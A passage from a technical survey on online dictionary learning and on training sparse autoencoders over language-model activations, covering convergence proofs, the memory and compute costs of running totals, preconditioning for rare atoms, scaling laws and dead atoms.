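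One new activation changes the averages A/t and B/t by an amount proportional to 1/t, so the dictionary moves by at most a constant times 1/t. The newest code is optimal for the dictionary that produced it, so it adds nothing to the gap between the two functions. Mairal and colleagues use these facts to bound the surrogate's expected increase in one round by a constant times t^(−3/2). The sum of these bounds over all rounds is finite, so the surrogate's value converges.

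The same calculation shows that the gaps, each divided by t + 1, also have a finite sum. Since the sum of 1/(t + 1) is infinite and the gap changes only slowly, the gap must shrink to zero. In the limit, the surrogate touches the true loss from above and has the same slope where they meet. A dictionary that minimises the surrogate is then a stationary point of the true loss, meaning that no small permitted change lowers the loss to first order.

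### What the proof requires and delivers

The proof treats the data as independent draws from one distribution and makes three further assumptions.

- The data lie in a bounded region.
- The smallest eigenvalue of A/t stays above some positive constant, so that the surrogate has a single minimum.
- Each activation has a unique lasso code. More precisely, the atoms that are active, or on the verge of becoming active, stay clearly linearly independent.

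The first assumption is harmless for a language model, because its activations are finite numbers computed from a finite vocabulary and a limited context. Consecutive tokens are far from independent, but shuffling the activations across many texts reduces this dependence.

The second assumption fails whenever an atom goes unused, because its row and column of A are then zero. The third fails when two identical atoms are both active. Mairal and colleagues note that a small quadratic penalty on D would enforce the second assumption, and one on z would enforce the third. They left these penalties out of the analysis for simplicity.

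Under these assumptions, the expected loss converges and the distance between the dictionary and the set of stationary points goes to zero with probability one. The theorem does not guarantee the best dictionary, and Mairal and colleagues point out that no method in the literature could. It also does not establish how fast the algorithm converges or that it settles on one particular dictionary.

The guarantees also depend on the sparse coder. The proof carries over to non-negative codes, but Mairal and colleagues know of no such result for penalties that count the non-zero coefficients, so it doesn't cover codes from matching pursuit or a TopK encoder. The algebra of A and B still works for these codes, since it holds for any fixed codes, but the gap is no longer guaranteed to close. The surrogate remains an upper bound only on the loss computed with the best possible codes. If the coder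 is approximate, re-encoding an old activation can increase its error.

### Mini-batches, forgetting and unused atoms

The basic algorithm updates the whole dictionary after every sample, which wastes computation. Drawing η samples at a time reduces this to one update per batch. It also lets the solver compute DᵀD once and reuse it for the whole batch, as in matching pursuit.

For the smallest image problem below, with d = 64, m = 256 and about 10 active atoms, one pass over the atoms takes about 4.2 million multiplications, while coding a single sample takes about 0.2 million. With batches of 512, the two steps together take roughly 60,000 multiplications per sample. Mairal and colleagues found that batching made training at least ten times faster. In 2010 they settled on batches of 512, though any power of two from 64 to 1,024 worked about equally well.

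A second refinement reduces the influence of old codes. Before adding the new products, the algorithm multiplies A and B by a forgetting factor

β_t = (1 − 1/t)^ρ,

which gives the contribution from round i a weight of (i/t)^ρ at round t. Setting ρ = 0 restores the original method. The 2009 paper used a different formula, which behaves almost exactly like ρ = 1 until the number of batches reaches the batch size.

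The best value in the 2010 experiments was ρ = 15, which discounts older rounds heavily. A contribution from halfway through the run has a weight of 0.00003, and only the latest 4.5% of rounds have a weight above one half. Values of 10 and 20 gave nearly the same results, and with 100,000 samples or fewer, forgetting did not help. Evidently, codes computed with an early dictionary are worth discarding once there are enough new data to replace them.

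When the dataset is small enough to pass over repeatedly, replacing old contributions to the totals can work better than forgetting. Each time the algorithm revisits an activation, it subtracts the old products from A and B and adds the new ones, so the totals reflect only the latest code for each activation. This requires storing all the codes. A version that needs less memory builds a second pair of totals during each pass and swaps them in at the end, so no contribution is ever more than two passes old. Neither method helps when each activation appears only once.

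The first few updates can also move the dictionary too far, because A and B are then based on very little data. Starting from A = t₀I and B = t₀D₀ keeps the dictionary near its initial value, D₀, during these updates, as if the algorithm had already processed some data that D₀ fits perfectly. Mairal and colleagues found that this made little difference and that too large a t₀ slowed the first pass.

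Unused atoms need separate treatment because the update divides by A_jj, which is zero for them. According to Mairal and colleagues, every dictionary learning method sometimes produces atoms that are never or rarely used, typically after a bad initialisation. They replace such an atom with a randomly chosen training sample, and report that this usually works. For harder cases, they suggest starting with a small λ, so that more atoms are used, and raising it gradually, but they did not test this.

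### The original experiments

Mairal and colleagues set up three problems to test the method on 1.25 million patches from photographs, using a million for training and the rest for evaluation.

| Patches | Dimensions (d) | Atoms (m) | Active atoms per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, black and white | 64 | 256 | about 10 |
| 12 × 12, colour | 432 | 512 | about 40 |
| 16 × 16, black and white | 256 | 1,024 | about 40 |

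The comparison measured the loss on the evaluation patches against computing time on one processor core. A batch version of the same code, which re-encoded its entire training set before each dictionary update, ran on 10,000, 100,000 and a million patches. The online version reached any loss sooner than all three. The batch version ran quickly on few patches but learned a dictionary that fitted new patches less well, and on a million patches each update took a long time.

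The results against stochastic gradient descent were much closer. In 2009, Mairal and colleagues found that gradient descent could usually match their method on a given dataset if its learning rate was tuned. A high rate gave a better final loss but a slow start. The 2010 paper used a learning rate of the form a/(ηt + b), and after a search over a and b, gradient descent performed about as well on all three problems. The running totals therefore reduced tuning more than computing time. They have their own settings, η, ρ and t₀, but the results depended much less on these.

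Three random starts led to very similar losses, even though the problem is not convex. The paper did not compare the resulting atoms, which may differ.

To demonstrate scale, the researchers learned 256 atoms from about seven million colour patches of a single 12-megapixel photograph and used them to remove text printed over it. Two passes over the patches took about eight minutes on eight cores. Earlier work on this task had learned dictionaries from 200,000 patches. Seven million samples is respectable even today, but 256 atoms is now a small dictionary. Gemma-2-2B has nine times as many dimensions as the third problem in the table, and a dictionary of 16,384 atoms is sixteen times as large as the one in that problem.

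### Dictionaries for the layers of BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) were among the first to apply sparse coding to the inside of a transformer, two years before the current wave of sparse autoencoders. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, they studied BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google with d = 768. They expected the residual stream to carry directions from early layers into later ones, so they learned one dictionary for all the layers together.

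Their procedure has the same two steps as the online algorithm. They computed non-negative lasso codes with FISTA, an accelerated form of the standard lasso solver, and then fitted the dictionary by least squares with every atom limited to length one. However, their stated least-squares objective covers only the current batch of 200 vectors, whereas Mairal and colleagues sum over all past data. Minimising this objective exactly for each batch would fit the latest vectors at the expense of earlier ones, so such a scheme has to make small updates or carry forward some summary of the earlier data.

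A few words such as "the" make up a large share of any text, so they have a large influence on an unweighted fit, a problem that image patches do not raise. Yun and colleagues gave frequent words less weight in the dictionary update so that each word in the vocabulary would contribute about equally. It would be easy to do the same with running totals by multiplying zzᵀ and xzᵀ by a weight before adding them.

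Many of the atoms had recognisable meanings. One responded to "left" in the sense of departing. In the input layer, its average coefficient was the same whether "left" was a verb or not, but by layer 4 the coefficient almost separated the two uses. A simple classifier using only this coefficient identified the verb with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3%, and a conventional tagger scored 94.1%.

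Other atoms represented longer patterns. One marked measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, as in "56 inches (140 cm)". None of the 200 words that activated it most strongly fit this pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Yun and colleagues also tested an atom that marked strings of adjectives by editing sentences. Its coefficient fell from 9.5 to 5.3 when they masked all but one of the adjectives, and was zero on an unrelated sentence.

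The classifier result is the best supported of these, because it uses a corpus in which people had labelled each word's part of speech. The other results rely on the strongest activations of selected atoms, so they provide little evidence about what an atom's weaker activations mean or how many atoms have no clear meaning. None of the tests shows that BERT uses the atoms. The paper does show that a lasso solver and a dictionary fitted by least squares can find meaningful directions in a transformer without a learned encoder.

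### Solving for an autoencoder's dictionary exactly

Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, trained sparse autoencoders by alternating between the encoder and the decoder. Fixing the encoder also fixes the codes, so the best decoder has an exact least-squares solution. Their method, PAM-SGD, takes a few gradient steps on the encoder, recomputes the codes of the whole training set, and then solves for the decoder. Leaving aside the decoder's offset, whose effect is mainly to centre the data, the solution is

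D_new = (B + μD_old)(A + (α + μ)I)⁻¹.

A and B are the same matrices as before. α penalises large weights, and μ penalises moving away from the previous dictionary, much as t₀ does in the online algorithm. PAM-SGD rebuilds A and B from fresh codes in every round, so it doesn't need to discount stale ones. But it needs more than one pass over the data and must solve a linear system with m unknowns for each of the d dimensions.

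Budd and colleagues prove that an idealised version of PAM-SGD converges to a critical point, a set of weights at which the loss has zero slope. The proof requires an exact solution for the encoder as well, and a smooth activation rule in place of ReLU or TopK. They state that the proof does not cover PAM-SGD itself.

They compared PAM-SGD with ordinary gradient training on two datasets. The first was MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 dimensions, for which they used a dictionary of 256 atoms. PAM-SGD had a lower test error with both ReLU and TopK, and its advantage was largest when it trained on between 1% and 25% of the images. But with ReLU and the full training set, a small penalty on large weights made ordinary training competitive.

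The second dataset had up to 10,000 activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the dictionary had 4,096 atoms. With ReLU, PAM-SGD again did better than ordinary training, especially when data was scarce, and its codes were about 15% sparser. But they still had roughly 2,000 active atoms per token, compared with 2,400 for ordinary training. Each activation has only 2,304 numbers, so neither method's codes are sparse enough for interpretability.

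With TopK, which does enforce sparsity, PAM-SGD did worse. At small k its test error diverged. At k = 320 and k = 640 it was stable enough to compare, but it did worse than ordinary training at every data size, and its error peaked sharply at around 45% of the data. Budd and colleagues suspect numerical instability.

The size of the dataset suggests a more specific cause. Least-squares fits with little regularisation tend to generalise worst when there are about as many samples as unknowns, and 45% of the dataset is between 4,000 and 4,500 activations, close to the number of atoms (4,096). This would not explain why the ReLU version, which has the same number of atoms, stayed ahead of ordinary training throughout.

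The ordinary autoencoder in this comparison also had tied weights, meaning that its decoder was the transpose of its encoder, while PAM-SGD's decoder had no such constraint. Some of PAM-SGD's advantage may come from this difference rather than from the exact solution. An exact solve should also help most when data are scarce, and 10,000 activations is far fewer than the billion usually used to train a dictionary.

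## What the running totals cost at language-model scale

The dictionaries in Mairal and colleagues' experiments had at most 1,024 atoms, so A took up only a few megabytes. Dictionaries for language models have 16 to 33,000 times as many atoms. Because A grows with the square of the number of atoms, it goes from needing little memory to being too large to store.

### Memory and arithmetic

The matrix A is m/d times as large as the dictionary. The table gives the sizes for d = 2,304, the width of Gemma-2-2B, with 32-bit numbers. Its last column compares one pass over all the atoms with one encoder pass over a batch of 4,096 activations. All the figures are calculated, not measured.

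| Atoms (m) | Size of D | Size of A | Cost of a dictionary update, in encoder passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.15 GB | 1.1 GB | 4 |
| 65,536 | 0.6 GB | 17 GB | 16 |
| 131,072 | 1.2 GB | 69 GB | 32 |
| 1,048,576 | 9.7 GB | 4.4 TB | 256 |
| 34 million | 313 GB | 4.6 PB | 8,300 |

The last row matches the largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, though that model's width is undisclosed.

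The last column follows from the update formula. Computing Da_j for one atom takes dm multiplications, so a pass over all m atoms takes dm². Encoding n activations takes ndm. The ratio of update to encoding multiplications is therefore m/n, regardless of the model's width.

A larger batch therefore reduces the share of compute that goes to updates. With a million atoms and a million activations per batch, an update takes as much compute as one encoder pass. But at that batch size, a billion tokens would allow fewer than a thousand updates, and all the codes within a batch would come from the same outdated dictionary.

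The number of multiplications also understates the running time. If the algorithm handles atoms one at a time, it has to read the whole dictionary from memory for each atom, which adds up to about 10 petabytes per update for a million atoms. Processing the atoms in blocks avoids most of these reads.

Since A is symmetric, storing half of it is enough. Lower precision is riskier because A is a running sum. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so a total that grows by 1 at a time stops growing at 256.

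Storing A in full fills an accelerator's 80 GB of memory at about 141,000 atoms. The exact method is therefore practical on one chip up to roughly 100,000 atoms, though its updates take over 20 times as much compute as encoding. At a million atoms, it would need dozens of chips just to store A.

### What sparsity saves

A code with k active atoms changes at most k² entries of A. With k = 100 and a million-atom dictionary, that is at most 10,000 of 1.1 trillion entries. An algorithm could store only the entries for pairs of atoms that have occurred together.

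The saving from sparse storage depends on how unevenly the atoms are used. If the million atoms were equally common and independent, two given atoms would both be active on a token with probability (k/m)², or about 9 in a billion. After a billion tokens, the average pair would have occurred together nine times and almost every entry of A would be non-zero, so sparse storage would save nothing. Real dictionaries have many rare atoms, which leave more of A empty. Two atoms that each appear once in ten million tokens would coincide by chance once in 100 trillion tokens.

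With 34 million atoms, A stays sparse, because a billion tokens can fill at most 10¹³ of its 10¹⁵ entries. A is symmetric, so only half of the filled entries need to be stored. At eight bytes each for a value and its position, they take up to 40 terabytes, which is less than a hundredth of the size of the full matrix but over a hundred times the size of the dictionary.

Forgetting old data limits the growth of A more effectively. If the totals cover only the latest million tokens, A has at most 10¹⁰ non-zero entries when k = 100, which take about 40 GB if only half of the symmetric matrix is stored. Computing Da_j also takes less arithmetic, because it requires only the non-zero entries of a_j. For a million atoms, an update would then require at most as much arithmetic as 2.3 encoder passes, instead of 256. The time saved would be smaller than the reduction in arithmetic, because scattered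 memory access slows sparse operations. But discarding older data is a serious problem for rare atoms.

Mairal and colleagues observed that the large entries of A are often on its diagonal or, when a group of atoms is highly correlated, in that group's block. This may not justify dropping most of the matrix for an SAE, because they observed it in small dictionaries whose codes could be positive or negative, so products of coefficients could cancel. SAE codes are non-negative, so their products never cancel. In a million-atom dictionary where 100 independent atoms are active on each token with coefficients of 1, each off-diagonal entry is about 0.0001 times the diagonal entry, but the off-diagonal entries in a row add up to about 100 times the diagonal entry.

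### Approximating A

In the update u_j = (b_j − Da_j)/A_jj + d_j, an error in A_jj changes the size of the atom's step, while an error in Da_j can change where the atom eventually settles.

If we keep only the diagonal of A, Da_j becomes A_jj d_j, and the formula reduces to u_j = b_j/A_jj, a weighted average of the activations that use the atom. This average also includes what other atoms contributed to those activations. In the two-sample example from the previous section, it gives (1, 0.4) and (1, 1.2), but the correct directions are (1, 0.2) and (0, 1). Subtracting the mean activation from the data beforehand removes the average contribution of independent atoms, but not the contribution of atoms that tend to occur together.

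It is safer to recompute the errors x − Dz on each batch, as gradient descent does, and use the diagonal only for the step sizes. On the same two samples, one such step gives (0.981, 0.196) and (0, 1) after shortening. The squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.0020, nearly as low as the 0.0016 reached with the full A. A matrix used to rescale a gradient, as the diagonal is here, is called a preconditioner.

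Using only the diagonal does not account for atoms being updated at the same time. If two atoms are always active together with equal coefficients, each update corrects the whole error, so together they reverse its sign. With three such atoms, the error doubles in size at every step. The learning rate must therefore be small enough for the atoms whose activations overlap most.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, use a preconditioner that includes the average effect of this overlap. Their model, BeFOND, treats each atom as either on or off. It has no encoder and finds the probability that each atom is on by repeated correction. If π is the vector of the atoms' long-run firing rates, the preconditioner is the inverse of

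diag(π(1 − π)) + ππᵀ.

This is what A/t would be on average if the atoms were independent and every coefficient were 0 or 1. It takes only m numbers to store, about 2 MB for the largest BeFOND dictionary of 524,288 atoms, compared with 1.1 TB for A. Its inverse has a simple closed form. It loses any information about which atoms occur together more or less often than they would by chance.

A preconditioner can also keep the specific pairs but drop the history. According to Vafaii and colleagues, Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, rescales the decoder updates of a TopK SAE with a matrix of products of the actual codes, plus a damping term. When the codes come from a single batch, an algorithm can avoid building the m-by-m matrix. If the columns of Z are the batch's codes and those of R are its errors, then

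RZᵀ(ZZᵀ + αI)⁻¹ = R(ZᵀZ + αI)⁻¹Zᵀ.

The matrix to invert on the right is only n × n. For a batch of 4,096 it takes up 67 MB, however many atoms there are. But an atom that the batch does not use gets no update, and an atom that it uses only once gets a poor estimate.

Storing A in blocks falls between these options. Groups of 1,024 atoms would reduce A from 4.4 TB to 4.3 GB for a million-atom dictionary. Each group would have to contain the atoms that interact most with one another, and those interactions change during training. If the algorithm uses the blocks to compute Da_j, dropping the entries between groups causes the same bias as keeping only the diagonal, so the blocks are also better used as a preconditioner.

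Updating only the atoms that appear in the current batch loses much less. A batch of n activations uses at most nk different atoms, so the update takes at most as much compute as k encoder passes, regardless of the dictionary's size. For k = 100 and a million atoms, this is 100 passes instead of 256, and fewer if common atoms recur within the batch, though it saves no memory. An unused atom's own totals do not change, except that forgetting scales them all equally, which cancels in the formula. Skipping its update only delays the small corrections that its neighbours' movements would cause until the atom is next used.

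Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2016), in *Dictionary Learning for Massive Matrix Factorization*, reduced the work along the other dimension. Their algorithm computes each sample's code from a random subset of its coordinates and updates only the corresponding rows of B and D, while keeping A whole. They tested it on two terabytes of brain scans (2.4 million samples of 200,000 dimensions each). Using one coordinate in twelve, it converged in about 3 or 10 hours, depending on the strength of the penalty, compared with about 30 or 100 hours for the original online method.

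These savings do not carry over to language models. The method is for data with more than 100,000 dimensions and fewer than 1,000 atoms, where A is small and B is large. Language-model dictionaries instead have several times as many atoms as dimensions. Mensch and colleagues justify computing codes from a subset of the dimensions on the grounds that their samples have far more dimensions than there are atoms. A tenth of Gemma-2-2B's dimensions is 230, well below the k·log(m/k) ≈ 510 that compressed sensing suggests for 100 active atoms out of 16,384. Their brain-scan experiment also put the sparsity constraint on the atoms and not on the codes, so it did not test whether an algorithm can pick the right few atoms from a subset of the dimensions.

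### Old codes and rare atoms

A preconditioner only needs A to be roughly right, but the exact method also needs reasonably current codes, which is why it uses a forgetting factor. In *Online Adaptive Image Reconstruction (OnAIR) Using Dictionary Models*, Moore, Ravishankar and colleagues (2019) use a fixed forgetting factor to reconstruct video and medical scans from a stream of incomplete measurements. They recommend a factor close to one when the scene changes slowly. A frozen language model does not change, so the only reason to forget its activations is that the dictionary has improved since encoding them.

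Forgetting is harmful for atoms that are rarely active. Suppose the batches hold 4,096 activations and the forgetting factor is 0.9959, which gives the totals a memory of about a million tokens. An atom that fires once in ten million tokens has an average total weight of a tenth of one use. By the time it fires again, its previous use has a weight of about 0.00004. The new activation then determines the update almost alone:

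u_j ≈ d_j + (x − Dz)/z_j.

This direction makes the error on that single activation zero, so the atom jumps to fit whatever else was in the latest activation, including noise and the contributions of features the dictionary has missed. Without forgetting, the atom would average over about 100 uses in a billion tokens, making random errors ten times smaller.

Letting the totals cover more tokens as training proceeds is a partial remedy. Mairal and colleagues found that a schedule with ρ = 15 worked best for large image datasets. Under that schedule, the totals after a billion tokens carry the weight of about 62 million tokens, or six uses of this atom. Mensch and colleagues gave the newest batch a weight of 1/t^β in round t and found that training converged fastest with β between 0.85 and 0.95. With β = 0.9 and batches of 4,096 tokens, the totals would carry the weight of 289 million tokens,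 or about 29 uses. Both groups used far fewer atoms and data unlike language-model activations.

No single memory length suits every atom. An atom that fires on 1% of tokens is used 10,000 times in a million tokens, while one that fires on one in ten million needs a billion tokens to reach 100 uses. Each atom's totals could instead decay only when it fires. The rare atom's totals would then retain its last 100 uses, but most of those codes would have been computed with a much earlier dictionary. The entries of A would also no longer share one set of weights, so the updates would not minimise any single surrogate loss and the convergence proof would not apply.

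In any case, the proof guarantees little about rare atoms. It bounds the dictionary's movement in each round by a constant divided by tκ, where κ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of A/t. That eigenvalue cannot exceed the smallest diagonal entry. For an atom that fires once in ten million tokens with a coefficient of 1, the entry is 10⁻⁷, so the bound is at least ten million times looser than it would be for an atom that is always active. Such atoms are common in large dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that without countermeasures, up to 90% of the atoms in very wide SAEs are dead, meaning they never fire.

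The conflict is milder if the totals are used only to set step sizes. An outdated A_jj makes a step too long or too short, but the current batch still determines its direction. The diagonal of A is also small enough to keep for the whole run.

Vafaii and colleagues show that such scaling matters for rare atoms because the average gradient of an isolated atom is proportional to its firing rate. Under plain gradient descent, an atom that fires a thousand times less often therefore learns a thousand times more slowly. They prove that their preconditioner removes this difference when the codes are fixed and the products of coefficients in the batch match the values expected from the firing rates. If firing rates fall in inverse proportion to an atom's rank, the slowest direction among 16,384 atoms takes at least 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest under plain gradient descent. The ratio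 is at least 128 for Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, when the analysis holds Adam's scaling fixed, and it is 1 for the matched preconditioner.

The matching condition fails for an atom absent from most batches. If the atom fires once in a batch of 4,096 but only once in ten million tokens overall, its rate in that batch is 2,400 times its long-run rate, and the preconditioner magnifies its step accordingly. BeFOND uses an integration method that keeps such steps from overshooting. Rescaling can speed up learning from rare events but does not provide more examples of them, so the atom could still move most of the way to fitting one activation, which is the same problem that short memory causes.

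### Tests on language models

No one appears to have published a test of the full online method, with accumulated A and B, on language-model activations with 16,384 or more atoms. The closest test is the exact decoder solve by Budd and colleagues, which used 4,096 atoms. Because it used fresh codes in every round, it did not test the effects of old codes or forgetting. Its runs took three to seven minutes on a desktop computer with one graphics card, so they provide little evidence about how the method would perform on a stream of a billion tokens.

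Zhao and colleagues judged K-SVD and MOD, a batch method that also fits the dictionary by least squares, "often prohibitively expensive" on language-model activations, but do not report a measured comparison. Their judgement is right for the largest dictionaries if an algorithm stores all of A, but not for a streaming method at 16,384 atoms. With that method, all the dictionary updates for a billion tokens in batches of 4,096 take about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, four times as many as encoding those tokens once, and storing A takes only about a gigabyte. Most research groups would have the resources to run the comparison, which would show whether exact updates produce better atoms than gradient descent.

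The best evidence for the general idea comes from BeFOND, which replaces A with firing rates. Vafaii and colleagues trained it on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared it with SAEs trained on the same data and with Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens. With 524,288 atoms, the scores were as follows.

| Method | Training tokens | Sparse probing, one atom | Attribute disentanglement |
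|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best SAE with the same data | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

A different SAE did best on each measure. BeFOND led clearly on disentanglement but only slightly on probing, and the methods were even closer when the probe could use five atoms.

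BeFOND changes both how codes are inferred and how the dictionary is updated, so the table does not show how much the preconditioner contributes. The last row is the closest to a control, but it also uses a different inference method from BeFOND. On synthetic data with known features, Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND with separately tuned versions that used ordinary gradients for inference or learning. The full version recovered the features better and needed fewer dictionary updates. It also beat the SAEs at detecting the rarest quarter of 16,384 features.

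The comparison is by token count rather than computing time, and BeFOND takes more computation per token because of its repeated inference steps and more complicated updates. An atom that fires once in ten million tokens is used only five times in 50 million, so these results mostly concern more common features. They still show that a method can use information about past codes with half a million atoms without storing A.

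## Training sparse autoencoders on billions of activations

Training an SAE by gradient descent requires storing only the current encoder and decoder and a few extra numbers per parameter, with no running totals of past codes. Memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of atoms rather than its square. Most of the computation goes into running the language model to produce the activations and multiplying each activation by the encoder matrix.

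### From text to gradient step

A training run repeats five steps:

1. Run the language model on some text, up to the layer of interest, and record each token's activation.
2. Add these activations to a buffer that already holds many others.
3. Draw a random batch from the buffer and normalise it.
4. Encode and decode the batch, and take one gradient step on the loss.
5. Delete the batch, and return to step 1 whenever the buffer runs low.

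The buffer mixes activations from different texts. Neighbouring tokens usually share a topic and a language, and 4,096 consecutive activations might come from only four documents, so the gradient would depend on what those documents were about. A buffer of a million Gemma-2-2B activations takes 4.6 GB at two bytes per number and covers about a thousand texts of 1,024 tokens, so a random batch of 4,096 contains roughly four activations from each. Shuffling also discards the order of the tokens, which an ordinary SAE doesn't use because it processes each activation separately.

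The length of the texts also matters, because an SAE cannot learn a feature that the model computes only in texts longer than those used for training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a context of only 64 tokens in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI study of GPT-4, and acknowledge that this may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

Normalising activations lets the same training settings work across layers. Activation lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, which changes the balance between the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) divides all activations from a layer by one constant, so that their average squared length is 1, and then uses the same learning rate everywhere. Gao and colleagues instead scale each activation to length 1. This discards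 the information in its length, but stops a few very long activations from dominating the squared error. They believe the main effect is to give less weight to the first tokens of each text.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a typical training recipe that uses the Adam optimiser with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 activations. The default is 200,000 steps, which covers up to 819 million activations. The penalty weight λ rises from zero during the first 5% of training, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20%.

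Many recipes rescale every atom to length 1 after each step. They also remove the part of the gradient that points along the atom, because it would only change the atom's length but would still affect Adam's running averages. Anthropic dropped the fixed length and multiplied each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom, so shrinking a coefficient and lengthening its atom to match leaves the penalty unchanged. The team thought this change was its most important improvement since 2023.

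### Memory and compute

An SAE with m atoms has about 2md parameters. For each parameter, training with Adam stores the value, the gradient and two running averages, or about 8md numbers in total. The table compares this storage with that of the matrix A from the online method, for d = 2,304 and 32-bit numbers. The last two columns give the FLOPs (single additions or multiplications) needed to train on one activation, first with every matrix product computed in full and then with only the encoder's forward product computed in full.

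| Atoms (m) | SAE training state | Size of A | FLOPs, all products in full | FLOPs, encoder product only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.2 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.45 billion | 0.08 billion |
| 131,072 | 9.7 GB | 69 GB | 3.6 billion | 0.6 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 77 GB | 4.4 TB | 29 billion | 4.8 billion |
| 16,777,216 | 1.2 TB | 1.1 PB | 464 billion | 77 billion |

A is larger than the SAE's whole training state once the number of atoms, m, exceeds 8d, which is 18,432 here. At a million atoms, A is 57 times as large.

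The full count uses a rule of thumb that Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, also apply: a training step takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each activation. With 16,384 atoms, that gives

6 × (2 × 16,384 × 2,304) ≈ 453 million FLOPs per activation,

or 4.5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion activations. The total consists of six matrix products of equal size. Two of them compute the scores and the reconstruction, and the other four compute gradients. Five of the six can skip inactive atoms, and Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines that do so. The encoder's forward product has to stay dense, because the program cannot tell which atoms will be active until it has computed all the scores. Skipping the rest makes training up to six times cheaper in theory.

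Collecting the activations often takes more compute than training on them. A language model's forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, and Gemma-2-2B has about two billion parameters in its layers. Computing an activation from the middle of the model therefore takes around 2 billion FLOPs, over four times as many as a full training step for 16,384 atoms. Collection and training take equal compute at about 70,000 atoms, or about 430,000 with the sparse routines. One forward pass can supply activations for several SAEs of different widths and at different layers, so training many SAEs together reduces the collection compute per SAE.

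For very large dictionaries, the scores also need a lot of memory. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 activations in most of their experiments. With 16 million atoms, such a batch has 2.2 trillion scores, or 4.4 TB at two bytes each. They split their largest dictionary into 512 parts. The chips find the highest scores within each part, then exchange these candidates to select the top k overall. Large batches reduce the share of time that chips spend communicating, and with well-chosen settings the batch size had little effect on the loss at convergence.

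### How many atoms, and how many tokens?

Training compute is proportional to the number of atoms times the number of steps, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger dictionary means fewer steps. Researchers choose the balance by training many small SAEs, fitting a curve to the results and extrapolating it.

Anthropic first did this on a four-layer transformer, using the training loss as an imperfect stand-in for quality. The team found that in some cases, training half as many atoms for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but reduced the number of active atoms by 30%. Two SAEs with the same compute and nearly the same loss can therefore give quite different codes.

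Templeton and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude 3 Sonnet. Over the range they tested, the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of atoms grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps. They then trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer, each explaining at least 65% of the variance. They counted an atom as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

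| Atoms | Dead | Living atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many atoms as the smallest but only 11 times as many live atoms. The team trained the largest dictionary for the number of steps that its scaling laws predicted would minimise the loss for the available compute. That criterion does not require every atom to receive enough data.

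Gao and colleagues call this way of setting the budget "arguably unprincipled" for an autoencoder, because people use an SAE for its atoms and not for its reconstructions. They therefore trained a second series of TopK SAEs until the loss stopped improving. For GPT-4, they fitted the final squared error, as a share of the activations' variance, with

L(m, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

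Setting k gives a simpler formula:

k = 32: L ≈ 1.49 m^(−0.163) + 0.199

k = 128: L ≈ 2.14 m^(−0.221) + 0.177

At k = 32, the fit predicts an error of 0.42 for 131,072 atoms, 0.36 for a million and 0.30 for 16 million. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the team lacked the compute to train its 16-million-atom dictionary to convergence. Halving the part of the error that depends on m takes 71 times as many atoms at k = 32 and 23 times as many at k = 128. The fit's constant term is error that adding atoms would not remove, if the fit holds for much larger dictionaries. Larger language models in the GPT-4 family also needed more atoms to reach the same error.

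The number of tokens needed for convergence grew with the number of atoms, m, as about m^0.6 on GPT-2 Small and m^0.65 on GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, training 16 times as many atoms takes 6 times as many tokens and 97 times as much compute, so each atom gets only 38% as much data. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend has to break eventually, since the data per atom would otherwise approach zero.

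Under the statistical lower bound that Valentin and colleagues cite, learning 16 times as many atoms would require at least 256 times as many samples. The two results are compatible if current token budgets are far above the bound. If the budgets are not, the loss may level off before there is enough data to determine the atoms, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that training has run long enough.

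The 16-million-atom dictionary was trained on 40 billion tokens, or about 305,000 batches. Only 7% of its atoms were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. The two runs used different language models, activation rules, dictionary sizes and measures against dead atoms, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

### Why atoms die

An atom learns only when it is active. While its coefficient is zero, small changes to the atom or its row of the encoder don't affect the reconstruction, so both gradients are zero. If the atom's score is too low on every activation, it stays dead unless a change elsewhere, such as in the offset that all atoms share, raises the score.

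Atoms can stop activating for several reasons. An encoder row that starts out unrelated to its atom turns the atom on in the wrong places, so training lowers its score. An L1 penalty lowers the score of every active atom. With TopK, an atom must outscore nearly all the others to receive any gradient, so one that learns slowly at first can stop activating as the others improve. Larger dictionaries make the problem worse because each atom is active less often. With two million (2^21) atoms and k = 32, an average atom is active on only one token in 65,536.

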